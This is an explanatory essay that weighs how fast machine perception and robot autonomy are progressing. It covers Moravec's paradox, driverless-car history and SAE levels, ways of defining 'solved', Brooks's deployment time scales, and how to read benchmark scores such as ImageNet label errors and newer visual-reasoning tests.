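# Is progress on hard problems in machine perception and autonomy as fast as it looks? How to judge the pace against the difficulty that remains

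## The dispute, and what makes a problem hard for machines

Machine perception means turning data from a camera, microphone, touch sensor or other sensor into a usable description of what is there. Autonomy means carrying out a task in a changing setting without a person steering or rescuing the system. A car that picks out a cyclist in a video image has some perception. If it then takes a passenger across the city without a driver or remote help, it also has autonomy, at least on those streets. Researchers have worked on both since the 1960s, mostly with slow results on tasks that a small child does easily. Results have come much faster in the last few years, and people in the field disagree sharply about what that means.

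Most current systems learn from examples, called training data. Developers hold back other examples, called test data, to check how well a system has learned. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A good score carries over to real use only as far as real use resembles the training data. The two often differ, and researchers call this difference distribution shift. In a 2022 Scientific American article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, that drove straight toward a worker carrying a stop sign in the road and slowed only when the human driver stepped in. Marcus's explanation was that the software could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but failed on the unfamiliar combination.

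### The two views

People who think progress is fast argue that researchers are now solving problems within years or months that had resisted decades of work, mostly by one method. They train a large model on a lot of varied data, then adapt it to a particular task with a little more. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the robot-software company Physical Intelligence, made this case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. His median estimate was five years until a robot could run a household by itself. Patel asked why robots would not take as long as driverless cars, which Google began working on in 2009. Levine answered that engineers in 2009 could build perception systems good enough for a demonstration but got stuck when they tried to generalise them, whereas learned perception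 now generalises much better. He added that language models supply rough common sense, such as what might happen after walking past a "slippery floor" sign, and that a robot that folds a T-shirt badly can try again and learn from the mistake, which a driverless car can seldom do.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged robot builders with a list of household chores in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, arguing that a machine able to fold laundry was still far from general-purpose. The list included using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich, and he expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. That December, Physical Intelligence showed working demonstrations of most of the fifteen tasks in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). For most tasks the company had collected under nine hours of new data. As a control, it applied the same fine-tuning to a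 standard vision-and-language model that lacked the company's earlier training on robot data, and that model succeeded at none of the tasks. This suggests that broad prior training accounted for much of the success and that the next task may therefore take less effort.

Others in the business go further. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, spoke in January 2026 of a "ChatGPT moment for physical AI" and of a day when every car and truck would drive itself, as Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reported, adding that the day was some way off. Jim Fan, who leads a robotics group at Nvidia, predicted in a July 2026 talk, RAISE Summit's *Robotics* (2026), that robots would pass a "physical Turing test" within two to three years. Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, thought in August 2026 that such a breakthrough might be a decade away. After OpenAI released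 GPT-6 Astra, he cut his estimate to one or two years, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026). By then, a Stanford laboratory had paired Astra with a Unitree robot and had it tidy an unfamiliar kitchen with no training data from that room, but this was a single trial with no success rate given. All four men work for companies that sell robots, robot software or the chips inside them, which is a reason to give their evidence more attention than their predicted dates.

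Holders of the slow view mostly accept that the gains are real. They argue that developers solve the common, tidy part of a problem first, because data cover it best, and that whether anyone can rely on the machine depends on the part left over. Rodney Brooks (2026), who has built humanoid robots since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories, called the promises of humanoid-robot companies "just not plausible" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He observed that the robots in company videos grasp slowly, usually with a simple pinch, and that people remotely control the robots in live demonstrations of handling objects. He noted that the plans for home robots also depend on a remote operator. He expects robot hands to remain far inferior to human ones beyond 2036.

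Marcus argued in 2022 that the field was stuck on two old problems, reliability and handling unusual circumstances. Some of his examples are now out of date. He mocked GPT-3's arithmetic, for instance, but AI systems have since earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He has kept to his general criticism, though. A March 2026 post of his, which Simanaitis recommends in *A.I.'s Mirage Reasoning* (2026), is titled "The Mirage of Visual Understanding in Current Frontier Models".

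Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains instead about measurement. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she acknowledges "astounding progress". But she told Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* in August 2026 that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she argues that a model's benchmark performance rarely predicts what it can do in the real world.

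Recent failures give this side some support. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual questions that people answer at a glance, includes a picture of a wheeled robot lying upside down. The question is what the robot would need in order to move on its own. GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's current models, answered that it would need power and a program to turn its wheels. The human answer was that somebody must first turn it over. One hand-picked example can't show how often models fail, but in this case a strong model missed the most important fact in the picture.

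### Moravec's paradox

The robot-and-wheels mistake fits an observation the roboticist Hans Moravec made in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec tried to quantify the gap by comparing the nerve circuits of the human retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work. He estimated that matching one retina would take a billion computations per second, the full power of a leading supercomputer of the time. In *The Universal Robot*, he concluded that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.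 These figures are rough and treat ability as if it were all a matter of computing power, but the order in which they rank the tasks mattered more than the exact numbers.

His explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for it. Deliberate reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and we are not very good at it. We admire reasoning because it takes effort, but don't notice our skill at seeing and moving because every healthy person has it.

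Physical Intelligence accepts the story but draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. People cannot explain how they scrub a greasy pan, so programmers cannot write the instructions down, and language models cannot be trained on them because nobody posts them on the web. The company therefore sees the paradox as a shortage of data that can be fixed. This is one of the central disagreements between the camps. If the company is right, the problems will become easier as people record more of these tasks. Brooks thinks that the robot companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which itself builds humanoids, calls the premise that more data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

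Holson's experience supports both sides of the dispute. He had picked several chores because he thought they needed a sense of touch, but the company's robot did them with cameras alone, inferring force from how things bend and squash. He acknowledges he was wrong about that. But he also told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that each step toward generalisation seems to need about ten times as much data, which turns days of collecting into weeks or months.

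A more basic challenge came in January 2026, when the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines. Researchers ignore two corners of that plot. Tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, don't interest them, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, give them no progress to report. The two remaining corners show a strong inverse relation even if none exists across all tasks. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story, because reasoning about open-ended matters may depend on the same ancient machinery as perception and not be a separate skill. He notes that people stopped citing computer vision as a standard example of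 the paradox after the breakthrough of 2012.

The selection argument seems right, and it means the paradox fails as a general law. It does less to weaken the narrower observation that robots handle objects badly, which comes from watching them do it. The paradox also cannot be used to predict how long a hard problem will stay hard. Narayanan points to a distinction that sorts the cases better, between closed domains and open ones. In a closed domain, such as chess, the rules fix everything that can happen. Open domains include a kitchen, or a street where a man may walk by with a stop sign under his arm. In a closed domain, a developer can generate training data that cover what the machine will meet, so distribution shift hardly arises.

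### Hope and delay, 1966 to 2012

In the summer of 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT drew up a plan for students to build a significant part of a visual system before the autumn. They were to start with plain balls, bricks and cylinders, move on to objects with patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette packet, and finish with a program that named the objects in front of it. Neither the students nor anyone else managed this for decades. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. Moravec recalled the shock when the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

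Driverless cars have a similar history. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The best entrant covered a little over 7 miles of a course of about 140 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. Two years later six teams finished a contest in a mock town with moving traffic. The problem must have looked nearly solved to many spectators. In 2009 Google started the car project that later became Waymo, and Holson remarks that he could not buy a ride until 2024.

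Image recognition was an exception to this pattern, or at least a case where the delay ended. At the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, a neural network with many layers cut the error rate from roughly 26% to 15%. Within a few years, the method had replaced most others in computer vision. Brooks, who is not an enthusiast, writes that deep learning "unexpectedly crushed" its rivals after thirty years of slow but steady progress. According to Narayanan, the scientific ideas had largely been in place since the 1980s, but graphics chips had not been fast enough to run them.

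Moravec's rule of thumb for announcements of this sort was that each new fad produces some simple showcase demonstrations and then stalls on real problems. The rule held for years, but he was too pessimistic in counting neural nets among the fads. He was also too optimistic in hoping that general-purpose robots would be cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals sometime between 2000 and 2010. Understanding why a problem is hard evidently does little to help predict when it will be solved.

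### Speed and distance

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two quantities, speed and remaining difficulty. Speed is how fast some measured performance improves, and two measurements of the same thing at different dates are enough to calculate it. Remaining difficulty is the work still needed to get from present performance to a stated definition of "solved". It depends on the definition chosen and on the obstacles in between, and nobody can identify those obstacles from a chart of past results.

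The desert races show that progress can be fast while much of the difficulty remains. The longest run grew about eighteenfold in nineteen months. Someone who called that extraordinarily fast in 2005 was right, and so was someone who said that ordinary passengers would wait a very long time. More recently, *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the fastest robot at Beijing's humanoid games took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres in 2025 and 8.86 seconds in 2026, faster than any human has run it. In the same article, Karol Hausman, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, admits that people in his field, himself included, judge progress poorly, and that picking up a Coke can turns out to be very difficult. The sprint times accurately measure running speed, but faster running may not bring robots closer to doing household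 tasks.

Holson's chores show both the pace of progress and the difficulty that remains. Physical Intelligence demonstrated 10 of the 15 within about three and a half months, by Understanding AI's count (Scientific American says 11). Its robot succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and on almost all the tasks it took four to ten times as long as a person. Holson says it might not work at another table, under other lights, with a different sock. He now expects faster progress and has cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, but he hasn't changed his view of how much difficulty remains, with reliability and safety as the main obstacles. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* similarly notes that a robot that can do a task once is much easier to build than one that can repeat it hundreds of times a day for years.

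Brooks separates the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change through the whole economy, and thinks people go wrong by assuming all four are alike. A laboratory result can arrive in three months even if the product takes fifteen years.

Simple arithmetic shows how both camps can be right. A success rate of 52% leaves 48 failures in every 100 attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that developers halve the failure rate every year. It would fall to one in 10 after a little over two years, but take almost nine to reach one in 1,000. If they halved it every three months instead, it would reach one in 1,000 in a little over two years. We can't infer from the 52% how fast robots are improving or what failure rate a household would accept, and the optimists have different standards for success. Wang would consider the problem solved when a robot completes 80% of its assigned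 tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places. Fan's physical Turing test, as described in humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes*, requires that nobody can tell whether a person or a robot did the job, and a robot that leaves one task in five undone would fall far short of that.

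## Deciding what would count as solved

Wang's and Fan's standards for a capable robot are both incomplete. Wang gives a success rate and says roughly where the robot must achieve it, but not how long it may take or whether a person may help by remote control. A robot under remote control might pass Fan's test, since nobody could tell from the finished job whether a person had controlled it. With standards like these, two people can agree on everything a robot did and still disagree about whether the problem is solved. The first step in judging progress is therefore to write down a definition of "solved", preferably before seeing the results.

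A usable definition has four parts:

- **Operating conditions:** the places, speeds, weather and other limits within which the system must work.
- **Human help:** which kinds of help people may give and how often. Help includes remote advice, remote control and rescue on site.
- **Failure rate:** what counts as a failure, and how many failures per mile, per trip or per attempt are acceptable.
- **Cost or speed:** how the system must compare with a person doing the same job.

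If any one of these is missing, both sides can claim to be right. Airport shuttles have run without drivers on enclosed tracks for decades, so if the operating conditions aren't stated, an optimist can say driverless transport was achieved long ago, while a sceptic can point to a mountain road in winter and say engineers have barely started.

Human help poses the same problem for judging food-delivery robots. Brooks, in his summer 2026 review *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts at least three people in every delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over when something goes wrong. The maker can still call the trip along the pavement autonomous, even though the delivery involves all of these people.

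Even if such a robot failed on only 1% of its trips, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day would fail ten times a day. Speed matters too. Physical Intelligence's robot did Holson's chores but mostly took four to ten times as long as a person.

A definition of "solved" needs to cover both cost and human help, even though the two are connected. A remote worker who watches one car all day costs about as much as a driver. One who answers occasional questions from many cars costs far less per car, though both services need people. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of Brooks's forecasts, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), made the same point about factories, arguing that automation paid off because one operator could run eight machines.

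### What the SAE levels cover

Driving already has a well-known set of definitions. SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, and its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the current wording. The levels mainly describe how a person and a machine divide the work.

| Level | Who drives | Who deals with a breakdown or the end of the operating conditions | Operating conditions |
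|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | The person | Not applicable |
| 1 | A person, while the system handles either steering or speed | The person | Limited |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, while a person watches the road and steps in | The person | Limited |
| 3 | The system | A person, who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | The system | The system, which can bring the car to a safe stop | Limited |
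| 5 | The system | The system, which can bring the car to a safe stop | Any in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive |

The levels specify little about operating conditions, as the table shows. "Limited" could mean a fixed route on a university campus in daylight or a whole city at night in the rain. An airport shuttle and a city taxi can both be Level 4. SAE International warns that the numbers do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, and that a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather may be technically harder to build than a Level 4 system on an enclosed course. It says an accurate description of any system from Level 1 to Level 4 must include both the level and the operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain.

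SAE International's definitions allow more human help than many people assume, but they separate remote assistance from remote driving. In one example, a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane that looks too big to drive over. A remote worker sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. This is remote assistance, and the car stays at Level 4, because it still does all the steering and braking. A remote worker who steers or brakes in real time is driving, which SAE International does not count as automation. If the system relies on a remote person to take over when it fails, it is only Level 3. But the definitions set no limit on how often a Level 4 car may request assistance, so a car that does so at every junction could have the same level as one that does so once a year.

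The levels also leave out failure rates and costs. Manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the system to do, and SAE International says that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when it has a test driver ready to intervene. A system designed for Level 5 does not automatically lose that label when it meets a road it cannot handle. Someone who hears that a company has a Level 4 car therefore still has to ask where it works, how much advice it needs, how often it fails and what it costs.

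### Definitions that shift

Brooks complains that companies have changed the meaning of "self-driving car" to suit what they could build. The phrase originally meant a car with no driver, either on board or remote. People imagined a family car that would take its owner anywhere on request. Now the phrase usually means a taxi service whose cars can call on people in the background for help. He sees the same change in "flying car", which used to mean a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly, and now means an electric helicopter with several rotors. He expects companies to put humanoid robots on wheels too and still call them humanoid.

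Brooks argues that cars needing remote help fall short of Level 4. Under the 2021 text, he is wrong if the help is only advice. But SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists the terms for remote support among that year's additions, so he did not have that wording when he published his predictions in 2018. He has a stronger case about the everyday words. SAE International discourages "self-driving" because people use it in several incompatible ways. It also avoids "autonomous", and says a system that depends on outside parties for important functions is better described as cooperative.

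Many AI researchers have the opposite complaint, that people stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. They call this the AI effect. People treated chess, the usual example, as a mark of high intelligence until computers beat the best players. Many then dismissed the computers' play as mere calculation. Narayanan observes that people stopped citing computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox after 2012, which may reflect the same habit. If people remove every solved problem from the list of hard problems, the list will always make progress look poor.

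Critics accuse Brooks of doing something similar. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter argued that his standard for self-driving was so vague that nothing Waymo did could meet it. The commenter wrote that even if Waymo's cars needed help only once in 1,000 miles, Brooks could apply that rate to the 3.26 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, get 3.26 billion interventions, and still say the cars fell short. Others said he had moved the goalposts. One defender replied that cars operated by humans were not self-driving by any sensible definition. These mostly pseudonymous comments carry little authority, but anyone can check the charge against what Brooks has published.

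In 2018 Rodney Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", by his count eight years early. He still did not mark the prediction wrong, because people helped the cars remotely and passengers had less choice of where to get in and out than with a human driver. He had written "driverless" in the prediction and had not mentioned remote help.

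In the summer of 2026, Brooks relaxed the rule for a different prediction, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He decided to count taxis with remote operators. This was generous to his opponents because it made the prediction easier to refute, though he was not risking much, since Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aiming for ten in 2026. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, his only remaining objection would be the one about pick-up and drop-off points. The critics therefore have a reasonable case on the 2032 prediction, even though Brooks is right that many people had expected cars that needed no help.

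Both disputes would have been much smaller if someone had written down in 2018 how much human help a "driverless" car could have. The definition might have said that nobody may sit in the car ready to take over, and that remote staff may give advice no more than once per 100 miles. That would have kept a company from claiming success with cars that needed advice every five miles, and critics from rejecting a car that needed it every 500. Either side could still have proposed a harder or easier target later, but only as a new target that left the old result standing.

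A fixed definition can still be a bad one, and someone has to be able to check whether it has been met. Brooks noted in January 2026 that the taxi companies did not publish how often their cars called for help, so an outsider could not have applied the 100-mile rule. It also helps if someone other than the forecaster judges the result. One Hacker News commenter wrote that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on a third-party forecasting platform.

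### Brooks's four time scales

People who agree on a definition can still expect the wrong date if they confuse the four speeds that Brooks distinguishes. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates how long each process usually takes.

Research ideas take ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943 and settled on the dominant type by 1960, but neural networks did not become the main method for labelling images until 2012. Once an idea works in the laboratory, major variations on it often appear every six months or so.

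Hype can grow in months. In mid-2025, Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses. By the time he wrote the post, nearly all the AI advertisements he saw on them were for agents.

Deployment at scale usually takes twenty years or more even for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Hardware takes longer. In 1987, Brooks first saw a talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich.

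In his examples, electrification, air travel and container shipping took more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use to change the whole economy.

Brooks gives an example from machine perception in *Deployment at scale takes decades*. A robot that wanders through a building gradually loses track of exactly where it is. If it recognises a place it has already visited, it can correct its estimates of where it is and where it has been since that visit. Brooks and a group in Toulouse independently presented this idea, called loop closing, at the same conference in March 1985. Hundreds of people then worked for two decades to make it practical. Brooks had wanted to do it with cameras, and that became practical on a large scale only with cheap graphics chips.

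The most common error is to expect products to arrive at the six-month pace of a research rush. Physical Intelligence's three and a half months on Holson's chores came during such a rush. They are good evidence of how quickly researchers can now teach a robot a new task, but little evidence of how long it would take to build, insure and repair a million robots. Sceptics can make the reverse error of treating a taxi service's slow growth as proof that its cars drive badly, when the cause may be permits, factories or money.

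A reader of the post objected that these cycles seem to be getting shorter. Brooks answered that people in every earlier boom had also believed their time was different. This is a fair warning but a weak argument, because he chose the examples himself and did not measure whether adoption has sped up. He also admits he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would deploy its Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, from 46 to 582. His time scales are best treated as a rough record of what has usually happened, but the distinction between the four processes holds even if all of them are now faster.

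### Three definitions of "driving is solved"

The table below applies the four parts to driving. The numbers are illustrative, and someone with different needs could reasonably choose others. Driverless miles are miles driven on public roads with no person in the vehicle able to take over.

| | City taxi | National service | Any road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating conditions** | A mapped area of one city, day and night, in rain but not snow | All cities in one country and the highways between them, including ordinary snow | Any road and weather that a licensed person of ordinary skill can manage |
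| **Human help** | Remote advice and rescue on site, but no remote driving | The same, at most once per 10,000 miles | None during the trip |
| **Failure rate** | No more injury crashes per million driverless miles than human drivers have on the same streets, and at most 1 trip in 1,000 abandoned | The same crash standard on every type of road, and at most 1 trip in 10,000 abandoned | No more crashes or abandoned trips than a licensed person has on the same roads |
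| **Cost or speed** | Full cost and journey time within 20% of a taxi with a driver | Full cost and journey time no higher than with a driver | Full cost no higher than owning an ordinary car, with similar journey times |

The cost row uses full cost, including remote staff and rescue crews, because a company can keep fares low by running at a loss. This matters most for the city taxi, where the definition doesn't limit how often remote staff can advise the cars. If the cars need constant advice, staff wages will push the service over the cost limit.

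The any-road definition resembles Level 5 but is stricter about help, since SAE International allows a remote assistant even at Level 5. It still lets a car stop and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road, because a person would have to do so too.

Brooks's 2032 prediction, as he reads it, fits none of the three columns. It combines the limited area in the city-taxi definition with the ban on help in the any-road definition. His critics accept the limited area but allow remote advice, so they disagree with him almost entirely about one row of the table. None of the three definitions specifies how many people must use the service. Anyone who thinks driving is solved only when driverless cars are common has to add a number, as Brooks did with his 50 cities, and will probably wait longer for the answer.

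## Reading test scores in machine vision

Each definition of "solved" in the driving table includes a failure rate, and people who want to know a system's failure rate usually start with a benchmark. Machine vision is a good field for learning how to read benchmarks, because researchers have spent more than a decade re-examining its best-known one, ImageNet.

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that people sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. Starting in 2010, research groups competed every year on a subset with 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each test photograph, and its top-5 error rate was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the official label.

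### Percentages, error rates and odds

The error rates below come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the other columns follow from them by arithmetic. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure.

| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Accuracy | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 5.1 to 1 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 14 to 1 |
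| 2015 | 3.57% | 96.43% | 27 to 1 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 97.75% | 43 to 1 |

The 2012 winner's often-quoted error rate of about 15% comes from a version that the team trained on extra photographs. The organisers also changed some categories in the early years, but their own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), treats the results as comparable because the scale of the task stayed the same.

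The winning programs' accuracy rose more slowly after 2012, gaining 12.8 percentage points in the three years to 2015 compared with 11.8 points in the two years to 2012. But their odds of being right (the ratio of correct to incorrect answers) grew faster, by about 1.7-fold a year from 2012 to 2015 compared with about 1.4-fold a year up to 2012. An accuracy curve has to flatten as it nears 100%, even if the programs are improving as fast as ever.

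A rise from 90% to 99% takes the odds from 9 to 99, a factor of 11. A rise from 50% to about 92% takes them from 1 to 11, which is the same factor, although on an accuracy chart it looks more than four times as large. The reason for treating the two as equal comes from the theory of examinations. In a simple model named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

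where p is the chance of a right answer. A given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the system started. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so this holds only roughly.

People who have to correct a system's mistakes care more about its error rate than its accuracy. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts errors tenfold, while raising it from 50% to 92% cuts them only about sixfold. Neither accuracy nor error rate measures how much work the next improvement will take.

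In 2015 researchers at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, against 5.1% for a person. Their paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, calls this the first published case of a program beating people on the task. But the human figure came from a sample of 1,500 photographs, which gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 points, seven times the gap between the two scores. Many of the person's errors came from confusing similar categories, such as ImageNet's 120 breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. The researchers warned that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

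### Wrong labels set a ceiling

If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a program that always gives the right answer will score 95%. A program that scores 97% has probably learned to repeat some of the mistakes. Interpreting the last few points of a score therefore requires knowing how many labels are wrong.

Estimates of how many ImageNet photographs are mislabeled vary a lot. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first put the figure at 6% of the validation photographs, the ones researchers normally use for testing, after a program flagged suspicious labels and paid workers checked them. Experts then reviewed a sample of the photographs the program had not flagged and rejected about 16% of their labels, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%.

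In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had a trained team relabel all 50,000 photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Some mistakes are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others take an expert to spot, such as a North American sidewinder labelled as a Saharan viper that looks almost the same. A third of the photographs also show objects from more than one category. A program that answers "television" for a barbershop with a television in it is marked wrong under the old label, even though the answer is correct.

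The new labels allow a calculation of the ceiling. Volkov and colleagues set aside 1,886 photographs that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They rejected the original label for 4,150 of the remaining 48,114. A program that always named something really in the picture could therefore match the old labels at most 91.4% of the time, if it had only one guess. (The contest's five guesses were more forgiving, which is how the winners got past this limit.)

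EVA-02, the best of the ten models the team tested, scored 91.3% on the old labels, almost exactly the ceiling. But it scored only 91.4% on the new ones, so it still made many mistakes. The results for the separate groups of photographs imply that it gave the rejected label at least 1,300 times, presumably because it had learned the original labellers' habits from its training photographs. GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI that didn't depend on ImageNet's labels in this way, rose from 72.5% to 77.6% when the team corrected them, so the bad labels had exaggerated the gap between the two models.

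Wrong labels do the most damage in tests that researchers make difficult on purpose. If a program that correctly recognises 95% of photographs is tested on 1,000 of them, 50 with wrong labels, it will fail on about 48 of the correctly labelled photographs and nearly all of the 50 mislabelled ones. If a researcher then collects these failures into a hard test, about half of its labels will be wrong. This seems to have happened with ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that earlier models got wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in the set have a wrong label.

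### New photographs and unusual ones

A program might also do well because its developers have spent years adjusting their methods to one set of test photographs. A group at Berkeley checked this by building a new set of 10,000 photographs, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as possible. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that the models kept almost exactly the same order, and that the better ones lost less. If developers had merely tuned their programs to the old photographs, the later models should have lost more. More likely, the new photographs were slightly harder, and even this small distribution shift lowered the models' scores.

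The loss shrinks partly because of the percentage scale, so a smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean that a newer model copes better with change. Suppose one model scores 75% on the old photographs and 63% on the new, while a better one scores 80% and 69.4%. The gap narrows from 12 points to 10.6, but for both models the odds of a correct answer on the new photographs are 57% of the odds on the old.

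The same year, researchers at MIT and IBM released ObjectNet, which used a much larger shift. They had people photograph household objects at home from odd angles, in odd positions and against odd backgrounds. The set has about 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Models that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet.

Later models closed a good part of this gap. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which it had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the standard network 32.6%. Because their ImageNet scores were equal, the percentage scale can't explain this difference. The result supports the optimists' argument that broad training data help a system with pictures unlike those in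 the test it was built for.

The gap has not gone away entirely. In 2026 Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on ordinary photographs and on toys, drawings and other imitations of the same objects. All ten did worse on the imitations. EfficientNetV2, a network of the older kind, lost 9.8 points, and GPT-5.4 lost 2.3.

They also estimated that at least 436 labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong, and another 436 in the part of ObjectNet they could check. Their method assumes that when two good models agree, the models are right as often on the new pictures as on the old. That is doubtful for ObjectNet, because its makers chose pictures that would mislead models. Some of the ObjectNet labels counted as wrong may be correct, with both models making the same mistake.

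### Tests of basic sight

Naming an object uses only a small part of sight. In 2026 several groups tested multimodal models (language models that accept pictures as well as text) on visual tasks people do without much thought, such as counting or following a line.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. On a 20-question version, Gemini did better than three-year-olds but about 20 points worse than six-year-olds, though all the children came from one school. One question showed three tangled lines leading from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini switched lines at a crossing and matched two of the pieces to the wrong bin. When the task was to count stacked blocks, some of them hidden,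 no model got more than 20.5% right, while the adults made no mistakes.

Scores on these questions have since risen quickly. NVIDIA lists 85.7% for Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when it can run Python programs. The odds of a correct answer have therefore risen from about 1 to 1 with Gemini to 6 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 for adults. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable, because Gemini had no such tool and Kimi K3's score comes from a partner company rather than an independent tester. Some of the BabyVision researchers also work at Moonshot, and the BabyVision team had built 1,400 practice questions of the same kind. Moonshot was therefore in a good position to train for the test, though that doesn't mean it did.

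Other researchers have written new questions that bring scores back down. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that could not be solved from one verbal description of the picture. Their software draws, for example, a tangle of loops, so the correct count is known exactly. An image generator then turns the drawing into a photorealistic image of ropes on driftwood. Three people averaged 96.1%, which suggests that the answers still matched the images. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%) and none in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5, a leading model in reasoning and programming, solved 3.5%. Three coding agents, which could write and run their own image-analysis programs, solved between 24.7% and 50.6%.

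*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, tested eight models on 2,876 questions. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6%, but got only 27.5% on counting. Models had three attempts at each question and got credit if any attempt was right, so Astra's average success on a single attempt could be anywhere from 22%, if it was right exactly once on each question it solved, to 65.6%, if it was right every time.

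The selection of questions has the opposite effect. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people had all answered it correctly, then removed the ones that models already found easy. This puts people at 100% by design and keeps the models' scores low. It may also raise the share of faulty questions, if any remain, as in ImageNet-Hard. Astra's 65.6% is a fair measure of its performance on the remaining questions, but it doesn't show that the model fails to see a third of what people see.

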